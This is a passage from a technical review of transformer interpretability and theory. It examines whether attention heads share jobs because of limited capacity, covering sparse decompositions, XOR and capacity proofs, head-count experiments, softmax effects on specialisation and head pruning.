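### Other units that cross heads

Kissane and colleagues inspected GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders, which can also represent a job shared by several heads, because a single feature can draw on all the heads in a layer. For each text, the researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to a feature.

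These features helped explain why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. In GPT-2 Small, these heads partly divide the work. Some respond mainly when a long stretch of text before the current token matches an earlier passage, while others generally need only a short match. Further tests confirmed this difference.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a low-rank sparse attention module to replace each attention layer of Pythia-160M. Each module has about 6,000 narrow heads instead of the original 12. Each narrow head writes along only one direction, and only the 64 most active heads contribute at any token. Groups of 64 heads share the same query and key weights.

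The researchers calculated how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each narrow head's output. About half of the narrow heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. For example, a narrow head that predicts "you" by induction drew almost equally on two original heads, both of which perform induction. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for the share of narrow heads spread over several original heads, about 25%.

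One job can still be spread over several units when the units are smaller. In a similar substitute for Llama-3.1-8B, three narrow heads bring the first number of "36+62=" to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether features need several heads. They trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer model. These transcoders detect a feature at one token, move it to later tokens and convert it into part of the layer's output. Each feature moves according to its own weighted combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads.

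Jermyn and colleagues compared this with a version in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. It also more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some advantage for the unrestricted version was to be expected, because it can always reproduce the restricted one and can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, which no single head can do. The researchers still treat the size of the gap as moderate evidence for attention-head superposition.

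They also found signs of sharing across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. However, the residual stream carries much of the same information through both layers, so their value vectors would share features even if the heads did unrelated jobs.

These methods use different units, and some leave out half of what a head does:

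| Work | Unit | Can it span heads? | Does it break down why a head attends where it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | A direction in the joined outputs of a layer's heads | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues | A narrow head that writes along one direction | Yes | Partly, since groups share queries and keys |
| Jermyn and colleagues | A feature that moves by a mix of head patterns | Yes | No, it takes the patterns as given |
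| Bushnaq and colleagues | A rank-one part of a weight matrix | Yes | Yes, through pairs of query and key parts |
| Franco and Crovella | A rank-one part of one head's QK matrix | No | Yes |

The last row, by contrast, covers units smaller than a head. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each head's QK matrix in GPT-2 Small into 64 terms. On the name-completion task, 20 or fewer of these terms typically accounted for a head's attention score, and often only two or three did. Each term belongs to a single head, so a job shared by several heads would appear as separate pieces.

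The QK circuit has been harder to break down than the OV circuit. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of features that each read one direction, but couldn't match the originals closely with a reasonable number of pairs. The substitute built by He and colleagues became much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Choosing where to attend may need many dimensions, even when the information moved has only one.

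### Could the methods create the spread?

Nearly all these methods favour descriptions with few active units. If two heads often do similar things at the same time, one unit that spans both keeps the number of active units lower than two units would. A method could therefore report a shared job where the model has two heads with similar jobs. The "you" example is consistent with this, because each of its source heads performs induction on its own.

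Merging can also combine unrelated jobs. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a single subcomponent did two such jobs, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty on frequently active subcomponents to discourage this. No term in their training objective rewards a subcomponent for staying within one head, so small weights in the other heads can persist with little effect on the loss.

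However, the methods do find jobs located mainly in one head. About half of the narrow heads in Pythia-160M come mainly from one original head, and the detector for "there is" has most of its weight in one head. The single-head transcoders also provide evidence that the spread across heads is not purely an artefact of the methods, since forcing each feature into one head made the description worse.

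As a control, researchers could test a method on a model in which each head is known to do its own job. If the method also found shared units there, its findings of sharing in real models would be less convincing. For the recent-token behaviour, researchers could remove subcomponent 316's contribution from one head at a time. Unlike the ablation across all heads, this would show whether later layers need the heads' combined contributions or can use each one separately.

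## What theory says a limited number of heads can do

Heads may share jobs because a layer has too few heads to give each job its own. A layer's QK circuits can store only a limited number of relations between tokens, and one head's output can serve only a limited number of purposes at once. Researchers have proved limits of both kinds for simplified attention layers.

### How many relations a layer can store

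Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses a graph to represent what a layer has to store. The graph has $m$ items, such as the tokens of a vocabulary, and $m'$ arrows between them. An arrow from "Paris" to "France" means that "Paris" should attend to "France". Given any selection of the items, the layer must find every arrow between the selected items.

The model leaves out the OV circuit, because that circuit can't repair a failure to attend to the right place. Each item has a fixed vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. Every head scores each pair of items with queries and keys, and the layer counts a pair as related if any head's score exceeds a threshold. Adler measures the size of the layer by its key budget, $D_K = h\,d_k$, the number of heads times the number of dimensions in each head's keys. A layer of GPT-2 Small has a budget of 12 × 64, or 768.

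A counting argument gives a lower bound on this budget. The query and key matrices contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ numbers. If each number has $b$ bits, the matrices have at most $2^{2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K}$ possible settings, and each setting produces one graph. To be able to store any graph with $m'$ arrows, the layer needs at least as many settings as there are such graphs. Leaving aside the few bits in the threshold, this means

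$$2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K \;\ge\; \log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_K=\Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}\right)$$

$\Omega$ means that the budget must grow at least this fast, up to a constant factor. Adler proves the same growth for weights of unlimited precision if the scores clear the threshold by a fixed margin and the weights and vectors are bounded in size. Both proofs assume that the items' vectors are not tailored to the particular graph, because the budget includes only the query and key weights.

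Suppose there are 1,024 items, each with one target, and the model's width is 64. Then $m'/d_{\text{model}}$ is 16 and $\log_2(m^2/m')$ is 10, which gives a budget of 160. Doubling the width halves the budget to 80. Giving each item four targets at the original width raises it from 160 to 64 × 8, or 512.

These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the requirement grows but not how large it is. With 16-bit weights, for example, the counting argument alone gives a minimum budget of only 6 for the one-target graph.

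### Why several narrow heads can store more than one wide head

Adler shows that splitting the budget across many heads helps even when each item has only one target, because it reduces interference between items. This benefit can't come from letting a token attend to several others at once, which is a common explanation for having many heads.

In the example, 1,024 vectors share 64 dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. If the vectors are random and have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is typically about 0.125 in magnitude. In Adler's design, each item has a signature, a random string of +1s and −1s with $d_k$ entries. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. A correct pair therefore scores about $d_k$, while for other pairs the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

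The overlap between vectors spoils this slightly. Each query also contains faint traces of the signatures meant for the other items that the head handles. If a head handles $B$ items, the main part of this noise has a size of about

$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k\log m}$$

To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of the correct score, $d_k$ must be at least of order $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. Halving the number of items per head cuts the required key dimension to a quarter but doubles the number of heads, so the total key dimension across heads halves.

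| Heads | Items per head | Key dimension per head | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| 4 | 256 | 160 | 640 |
| 16 | 64 | 10 | 160 |

The figures again omit constant factors. With 16 heads, the design's budget grows at the same rate as the lower bound. Splitting the budget among more heads would not help, because each head needs roughly $\log m$ dimensions just to tell the signatures apart.

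The table compares versions of one design, and Adler does not prove that every single-head design would need so large a budget. The first two rows also can't be taken literally. At a width of 64, a QK matrix has rank at most 64, so keys longer than that can't make a head more capable. These rows are best read as a sign that the design breaks down when each head handles too many items.

Splitting helps only because the layer takes the highest of the heads' scores. If it added them instead, 16 narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head with their queries and keys joined end to end. Softmax also suppresses interference between heads, but less efficiently. Adler's design for softmax heads needs an extra factor of $\log m$, which reduces the predicted saving in the example from 16-fold to about 1.6-fold. It is unclear whether a better design could avoid this factor.

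### Sharp thresholds in trained layers

To see whether training finds such solutions, Adler trained query and key weights at widths of 16 to 64 on random one-target graphs with 64 to 512 items. As the budget increased, performance jumped from poor to nearly perfect over a narrow range. The smallest sufficient budget was close to proportional to $(m\log m)/d_{\text{model}}$, a relationship that explained 94% of its variation.

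A single head often failed at every budget tested. The best number of heads grew with the number of items per dimension. At 16 items per dimension, as in the example, the fitted line gives about 20 heads. The best heads were narrow, with 5 to 24 key dimensions. In further tests with up to 16 targets per item, the required budget depended on the number of relations rather than the number of items.

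A more realistic experiment used a complete transformer block and the GPT-2 vectors for 6,144 common tokens. Each prompt contained 16 pairs of tokens and a query token. The model had to recall which token always goes with the query token, find the pair containing the recalled token, and output the other token in that pair. Each pair occupied one position, so the model never needed to attend to two positions.

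With a total budget of 512, the best models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy. With one head and a budget of at least 256, the model got almost every answer wrong in some runs, and its accuracy levelled off at about 81% in the others. Because results varied this much between runs with the same settings, part of the problem was that a single head was harder to train. The difference between one head and several therefore does not measure capacity alone.

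Heads can also be too narrow. When Adler split 64 key dimensions into eight heads of 8, performance suffered. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) proves a much stronger limit for a different task, returning the vector closest to a query vector. One full-rank head can do this to any accuracy. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and each head has rank $r$, reaching a relative squared error of $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads when $d$ is large. When $r$ is an eighth of $d$, that is 64 heads for an error of 1/2 and 4,096 for an error of 1/4, ignoring constants.

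The results differ because they concern different tasks. A list of relations is easy to split among heads, since each head can handle its own items. The distance between two vectors is harder to split because it depends on all their dimensions together, and each narrow head compares only a few. Whether more heads or wider heads are better therefore depends on what the layer has to compute.

### One head cannot compute XOR

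Storage limits concern where a head can attend. Even a head that could attend anywhere would output a weighted average of what it reads, which limits what the rest of the model can extract from that output.

The simplest example is XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?* (Viswanathan, 2026) proves that one head followed by a linear classifier can't compute it. A linear classifier answers 1 if a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's output exceeds a threshold. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) extends this result to more bits and other tasks.

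Suppose a head attends to two bits from a separate query token and treats both positions alike. Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the exponentials of its attention scores for 0 and 1, and let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the vectors it writes for them. Its outputs for the four inputs are

$$z_{00}=v_0,\qquad z_{11}=v_1,\qquad z_{01}=z_{10}=\frac{\alpha_0v_0+\alpha_1v_1}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1}$$

The weights on $v_0$ and $v_1$ in the last expression are positive and sum to one, so the output for the mixed inputs lies on the line between the outputs for 00 and 11.

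Now take any linear classifier with weights $w$ and threshold $\theta$. To answer 0 for both 00 and 11, it must satisfy $w\cdot v_0\le\theta$ and $w\cdot v_1\le\theta$. But then

$$w\cdot z_{01}=\frac{\alpha_0\,(w\cdot v_0)+\alpha_1\,(w\cdot v_1)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1}\;\le\;\theta$$

The classifier also outputs 0 for the mixed inputs, which is wrong. The proof holds for vectors of any size or precision, so a wider head would fail in the same way.

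Viswanathan's version also covers heads that treat the two positions differently and can attend to the query token. The outputs for 01 and 10 may then differ. Each output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both the sum of a term for the first bit, a term for the second bit and a constant. Between them, the inputs 00 and 11 contain each bit value once in each position, and so do 01 and 10. If $Z$ is the denominator for each input, it follows that

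$$Z_{00}z_{00}+Z_{11}z_{11}=Z_{01}z_{01}+Z_{10}z_{10},\qquad Z_{00}+Z_{11}=Z_{01}+Z_{10}$$

Dividing the first equation by the sum in the second gives a point on both the line between $z_{00}$ and $z_{11}$ and the line between $z_{01}$ and $z_{10}$. This point would have to fall on both sides of the classifier's threshold.

Two heads are enough. One gives each 0 a score of 1 and every other token, including the query token, a score of 0, and outputs the total attention weight it puts on 0s. The other does the same for 1s.

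| Input | Head for 0s | Head for 1s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A threshold of 1 now separates the mixed inputs from the others. This works because a second matching token adds less weight than the first. Replacing the linear classifier with an MLP would also solve the problem, even with only one head. Real transformers have MLP blocks after their attention layers, so the result does not mean a one-head transformer can't compute XOR.

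### More bits need more heads

The XOR of $n$ bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Hsu and Xu consider a layer with $H$ heads whose output goes into a polynomial of degree $D$, with the sign of the polynomial giving the answer. They prove that such a model can compute $n$-bit XOR only if

$$D\times H\;\ge\;n$$

For 12 bits, a linear classifier needs 12 heads, while a polynomial of degree 3 needs only four.

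The proof again treats each head's output as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in the bits. Adding $H$ such fractions over a common denominator gives a numerator of degree at most $H$. Applying a polynomial of degree $D$ and clearing the denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial in the bits of degree at most $DH$. Averaging over all orders of the bits turns this into a polynomial in the number of 1s, with the same signs. As that number goes from 0 to $n$, the correct answer changes $n$ times, so the polynomial must cross zero $n$ times and have degree at least $n$.

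Hsu and Xu also construct a layer for every $D$ and $H$ with $DH \ge n$, so the bound can't be improved. Extra dimensions or precision can't make up for too few heads.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that, for linear classifiers, the same exact requirement holds when heads can also use position. With $k$ heads, a layer can compute XOR for $k$ bits but not for $k+1$. They also show that a layer with $2^n$ heads can compute any function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. At 20 bits, this lower bound is about 2,600 heads, ignoring constants. However, most of these functions are arbitrary tables of answers with no pattern, so the figure is weak evidence of how many heads language requires.

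### Finding the smallest and largest numbers together

XOR is an unusual task for an attention layer. Hsu and Xu's other main example is closer to two heads with separate tasks. The input is a list of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$, and two linear classifiers read the layer's output, one to identify the smallest number in the list and the other to identify the largest.

A single small head is enough to support either classifier alone. To find the smallest number, the head puts nearly all its attention on that number, so its output almost equals the number's vector. The vectors can be strings of +1s and −1s with about $8\ln M$ entries, which is long enough for the classifier to tell them apart. A second head can find the largest number by putting nearly all its attention on that one instead.

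A single head that finds both the smallest and the largest number in a list has to use the same attention weights for both classifiers. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that any assignment of weights to the numbers from 1 to $M$ contains a set of about $\sqrt{M}$ numbers whose weights never fall, or never rise, as the numbers get larger. If the weights never fall, the smallest number in a list drawn from this set gets no more attention than any other. The classifier for the smallest number can then succeed only if that number's vector is clearly different from those of all the larger ones. This must be true for nearly every number in the set, but a space with few dimensions and limited precision can't fit that many distinct vectors. If the weights never rise, the same problem affects the largest number.

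Suppose the vectors have $d$ dimensions, $p$ binary digits after the point and length at most $\ell$. Hsu and Xu prove that a single head needs

$$d\,(1+p+\log_2\ell)\;\ge\;\min\left\{\left\lfloor1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\left\lfloor\frac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

For a list of a million numbers, each up to a trillion, the left-hand side must be at least 499,999. Each head in the two-head solution has 222 dimensions, which makes the left-hand side only about 1,090. For a hundred numbers up to 10,000, the left-hand side must be at least 49, and it is already about 300 for the small heads. The theorem therefore shows a large advantage for two heads on very long lists but rules out very little on short ones.

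The two classifiers need different information from the same position at the same time. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does not have this problem because its three jobs arise at different tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model, in which two heads ranked the tokens in opposite orders, is a closer parallel.

### When a neural network must separate what the heads merged

Hsu and Xu don't know whether their result on smallest and largest numbers would still hold if a neural network replaced the linear classifiers. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in which a feed-forward network, equivalent to an MLP block, processes the heads' output.

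Their targets depend on $D$ separate features of a sequence, where $D$ now stands for the target's intrinsic dimension. Each feature is the minimum of some function over a large part of the sequence. For example, the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because the largest number can also be found as a minimum by negating every number.

With at least $D$ heads, each feature can have its own head, and the network only has to combine them. The number of parameters needed for an error below $\epsilon$ then grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ that does not depend on the length of the sequence. With only $s$ heads, where $s$ is less than $D$, it grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^k$, with

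$$k=\frac{T/4-s-D+1}{(n+1)s+1}-1$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $n$ is now the number of dimensions per head.

The extra parameters are necessary because, with too few heads, at least one feature has no head focused on it. Two sequences can then need different answers because they differ in that feature, even though the heads' outputs are almost identical. The feed-forward network has to turn that tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. Yu and colleagues limit the size of each weight, so the network needs many weights to do this.

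For a target with four features and three heads of 32 dimensions each, the lower bound on the number of parameters at 4,000 tokens grows as the inverse of the allowed error raised to a power of about 8.9. Halving the allowed error therefore multiplies the bound by about 490. At 400 tokens the exponent is negative, so the bound doesn't rule out any model size. A single head can also avoid the bottleneck if its vectors are long enough to hold the entire sequence, but this is impractical for long texts.

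Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on a target that adds up four different maxima. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with the length of the sequence. With four heads, the predicted number, it fell to about one millionth of the target's variance and depended much less on length. But the sequences had at most 128 tokens, and at that length the bound for three heads is nontrivial only if each head has at most seven dimensions. The experiment therefore supports the predicted turning point better than it supports the formula for the exponent. Yu and colleagues also report similar turning points in small models trained on text retrieval and images.

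### From what is possible to what trained heads do

All these lower bounds are for a single attention layer. In a deeper model, later heads can use the outputs of earlier heads and MLP blocks, as induction heads do, so no single layer has to solve the whole task. Yu and colleagues conjecture that efficient solutions require at least $D$ heads in total across all layers. They have not proved this, but it fits their results from two-layer models trained on their artificial task. Hsu and Xu also leave out positional information and the rescaling of vectors between layers.

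The theorems concern which weights could exist, whether or not training would find them. A trained layer may therefore fail at a task that is well within its capacity, as may have happened in some of Adler's single-head runs. It may also split a task among more heads than it needs, as Greenspan and Wynroe's model did.

Real text also differs from the inputs in the proofs. Adler's lower bound applies to a layer that must be able to store any graph of a given size, including graphs with no pattern, but many relations in language follow rules. For example, attending to an earlier copy of the current token involves a separate relation for every token in the vocabulary, yet one head can handle them all by comparing the tokens' vectors directly instead of storing each relation.

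Adler's formula, applied to the width, key budget and vocabulary of GPT-2 Small and leaving out constants, implies that one layer could store roughly 37,000 arbitrary relations between tokens. Adler argues that researchers can't tell how close a trained layer is to its limit simply by counting its relations, because many relations share the same dimensions and heads do different things in different contexts. Adler suggests that trained layers have capacity to spare, because earlier studies found that many heads can be removed with little loss in performance.

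A polysemantic head, or a job spread over several heads, is not by itself evidence that a layer has run out of capacity. If limited capacity causes the sharing, giving a model more heads or fewer relations to store should reduce it.

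## Whether limited capacity explains shared heads in trained models

The researchers who found three useful behaviours in head 1.4 believed that the model uses one head for many purposes to save parameters, but they did not test this. Sharing can't reduce the number of parameters, because designers fix a model's size before training. It could still help the model fit more into that fixed size. On this reading, heads are shared because there are more useful jobs than heads, and a head that does three jobs leaves two others free for different work.

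### A three-layer model that failed

The researchers chose the docstring task because a model with four attention layers could do it and one with three could not. This was puzzling because the circuit they found needs only three layers. One of them thought the difference was a coincidence and expected a three-layer model to succeed if it had more heads or a wider residual stream. The researcher who had trained both models noted that the models were only 512 numbers wide and were trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code. The smaller model might have failed because it had too little data or capacity.

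They later found that otherwise identical three-layer models with MLP blocks do the task without difficulty. Three layers of heads are therefore enough when the model also has MLP blocks, which add no heads. But these blocks add parameters, so the model without them could still have been short of capacity in general.

The difference in the docstring comparison could also be due to chance, because the comparison involved only one model of each depth. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting weights. On a sequence-repeating task, some of the smaller models succeeded and others never did. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten versions learned the task, but at different points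 in training.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the model learned almost at once. The obstacle was finding the right attention pattern, although this result doesn't prove that the model's own query and key weights could have stored that pattern.

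### What a test would need to vary

To test the conjecture, researchers could train versions of a language model with different numbers of heads on the same text, then count the jobs each head does across a broad sample of text. If a shortage of heads causes sharing, the number of jobs per head should fall as the number of heads rises. Researchers could also keep the number of heads fixed and vary how many kinds of text the model learns. Each version would need several training runs because chance affects the results.

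Head size complicates the comparison. A layer's width is usually split among its heads, so doubling the number of heads halves the size of each and leaves the number of attention parameters unchanged. At a width of 768, for example, a layer's query matrices contain 768 × 768 parameters in total whether it has one head or twelve. A full test would therefore also add heads without shrinking them.

### Experiments with different numbers of heads

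In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) varied the number of heads at a fixed width of 512. Their design replaces the residual stream with two running vectors, one updated by the attention heads and one by the MLP blocks, and restricts how heads exchange information. They trained the models on school materials in mathematics, science and reading.

| Heads | Dimensions per head | Loss | Specialisation score | Average entropy of attention |
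|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

To calculate the specialisation score, Kerce and Fox averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts to get a vector $a_h$, then compared every pair of heads:

$$\text{specialisation}=\frac{1}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}\right)$$

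The score is 0 if all heads have the same average pattern and 1 if no two heads attend to any of the same places. It therefore measures how much heads differ, not how many jobs each one does. Two heads that each do three jobs would get a high score if they attended to different places.

The score can also rise simply because attention becomes more concentrated. If heads spread their attention evenly over 8 of 16 positions chosen at random, the expected score is 0.5, and it rises to 0.875 if they use only 2. Entropy fell in this experiment, so attention did become more concentrated. The heads also became narrower, so the result can't show that having more heads reduced the number of jobs per head.

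*SAS* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a more conventional model with 125 million parameters and a width of 768. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head, fell to 5.82 with 12, and then rose as the number of heads increased to 96. A single wide head has to perform every function of its attention layer, yet perplexity was only 4.5% higher than at the best setting. Sharing therefore seems to reduce overall performance only slightly, although an average over all text can hide a large drop on rare tasks.

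Baherwani and colleagues tested the effect of the number of heads separately from that of their size. With head size fixed at 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, adding heads improved performance on both of their artificial tasks. They then fixed the total width at 128 and split it into up to 128 heads of one dimension each. The one-dimensional heads quickly learned a task in which each output bit was the XOR of three of the 16 input bits. They learned the task with rows of cells much more slowly, probably because a head needs more dimensions to store information about which rule applies.

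The researchers suggest that extra heads help because each head learns its attention pattern independently, so with more heads, one is more likely to learn the right pattern. This would help during training even if fewer heads could store the solution. One model with eight heads improved suddenly when two heads together learned the pattern for a single output bit. The model had 16 output bits, so some heads had to serve more than one bit, but it still used two heads for one bit.

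*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes models with 1 to 16 heads that learned to infer a task from examples. The single-head model improved in distinct jumps, while the others improved smoothly. In the four-head model, two heads took one role and the other two took another, so here too the extra heads duplicated roles instead of taking on new ones.

### A task that needs two heads

Having too few heads can also make a model fail outright. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the name-completion task. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". The task had only six names and 60 possible sequences, and the residual stream had eight dimensions.

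| Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | About 50% probability on each of the two names |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Always correct |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | Similar to the model with two heads |

The two single-layer models have the same number of attention weights, so the single head doesn't fail for lack of parameters. If the head raises each name's logit in proportion to the attention it gives that name, the name that appears once must get more attention than both copies of the other name together. The first position must therefore get more attention than the second after "John Mary Mary", but less after "John Mary John". The head can't meet both conditions, because a single layer scores each position separately, so changing the third name can't change the ratio between the attention weights on the first two. If the head instead lowered the logits of the names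 it attends to, names that were not in the prompt would have the highest logits.

With two heads, one mainly raises the scores of both names, and the other mainly raises the correct name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If each change is 1 point, the correct name's score rises by 2 and the wrong name's score doesn't change. In the two-layer model, the later head relies on the earlier head's output. Adhikari (2026) attributes this mainly to interactions between queries and keys, while the earlier version of the paper emphasised queries and values.

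These models had only one task to learn, so they can't show what happens when many tasks compete for heads. Adhikari suggests that such competition may make the circuits in large models more complicated than each task requires. The experiment does show that one head cannot always combine two roles. Depth can make up for a missing head, so the number of heads a task needs can depend on the number of layers.

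### Independent processes in shared heads

Heads may also share work even when there are enough of them to handle it separately. Researchers have studied this with sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. To predict the next token, a model has to track the likely state of each process.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that models keep the information about each process in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. These subspaces overlap at first and separate during training. The arrangement saves space. For example, separate probabilities for five processes with three states each take ten numbers, while a joint distribution over all 243 combinations takes 242.

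*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that heads need not each handle a separate process. Some heads specialised in one process, some combined with other heads to handle one process, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data, which reflects how the influence of earlier tokens fades.

As with heads that attend identically, only the combined output matters, even when the attention patterns differ. In a simplified case, suppose head $h$ passes on information about process $f$ with strength $c_{hf}$. The layer's overall attention for that process is then

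$$E^f_{ij}=\sum_h c_{hf}\,A^h_{ij}$$

Two quite different pairs of heads can produce the same result:

| Head | Attention to the last token | Attention to the token before | Strength for process 1 | Strength for process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared head A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared head B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Specialised head A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Specialised head B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |

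Both pairs give process 1 overall attention of 0.9 and 0.6, and process 2 overall attention of 0.6 and 0.9. They use the same number of heads and make the same predictions, so accuracy alone does not favour the specialised pair during training. The researchers propose a similar combined measure, called effective subspace attention, for cases where the individual heads look uninterpretable. The number of heads is only one of several influences on how the heads divide the work.

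### How softmax and learning order can mix jobs

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model simple enough for them to derive how its heads change during training. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden directions, and the weights vary between sequences. Each head scores the vectors by their dot product with its own learned vector. The heads' average output should reproduce the vector that contains the signal.

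If the signal has a nonzero average, all the heads first move towards that average and remain alike. They later separate and learn the other directions, starting with the one along which the signal varies most. The researchers proved how this separation begins, and used simulations and less formal arguments for the later stages.

With ordinary softmax, the heads learned mixtures of directions. In one case with three directions and eight heads, they learned all eight combinations of the directions with positive and negative signs. Eight heads were enough to give each direction its own head, or even separate heads for positive and negative signals, so a shortage of heads doesn't explain the mixing.

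The researchers then replaced softmax with a version that compares scores across all the heads as well as all the tokens. If $s_{hj}$ is the score that head $h$ gives token $j$ and $b_h$ is a learned constant for each head, the attention weight is

$$A_{hj}=\frac{e^{s_{hj}+b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_{j'}e^{s_{h'j'}+b_{h'}}}$$

With this version, called Bayes-softmax, heads tended to learn single directions. Suppose one head scores a relevant token 4 and an irrelevant one 0, while a second head scores both 0. With ordinary softmax, the second head still divides its attention equally, so the average weight on the relevant token is 0.74. With Bayes-softmax and the constants set to zero, the average is 0.97 because the second head contributes almost nothing. An ordinary softmax head can't reduce its contribution when no token is relevant to it, so responding to several directions may make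 it useful more often.

The researchers found the same contrast when they hid images of handwritten digits among patches of noise. They used ten heads in both cases and changed only how the model normalised attention. Ordinary softmax produced heads that each mixed several digits, while Bayes-softmax produced heads with clearly distinct digits.

The model has a single layer with no MLP block, and its heads only copy what they attend to. A head in a language model can attend to the start token when its function isn't needed, so it may be under less pressure to combine tasks than a head in this model.

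A head may also look unspecialised because the model has had too little training data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found that heads specialised in grammatical relations appear in BERT, an older Google language model, as the training set grows. They also proved that, in a simplified model, specialisation begins at a sharp threshold in the number of examples. Too little data was also one of the suggested explanations for the three-layer docstring failure.

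### One mechanism counted as several jobs

A head that appears to be shared across tasks may do the same thing in each, in which case limited capacity isn't needed to explain the sharing. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a possible example. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes other possible examples in EuroLLM, Qwen and Gemma models. When the researchers made these heads attend more strongly to particular tokens, translation improved for different linguistic problems and language pairs. They suggest that the heads' outputs share a component useful in all these cases.

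The Pythia circuits for rare and common tokens also shared their main copying heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the core shared across token frequencies included every induction head they identified in the 1-billion-parameter model and seven of the eight in the 410-million-parameter model. If the same rule works for rare and common tokens, separate heads are unnecessary. Counting the two as separate tasks when testing the conjecture would overstate how much unrelated work the heads share.

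### Removing heads after training

If models had too few heads, removing some should noticeably reduce performance. In 2019, Voita et al. and Michel et al. separately found that many heads could be removed from trained transformers with little loss in performance. More recent experiments found the same on some tests but large losses on others.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) learned an on-off setting for each head that kept as few heads as possible while preserving performance on Wikipedia text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that attend most to the start token.

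| Model | Heads removed | Measure with little or no loss | Measure with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text: 10.08 to 9.16 | Memorised passages reproduced: 5,590 to 315 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text: 7.56 to 7.32 | Memorised passages reproduced: 20,000 to 4,726 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests: 64.8% to 64.1% | Accuracy on maths word problems: 39.2% to 26.3% |
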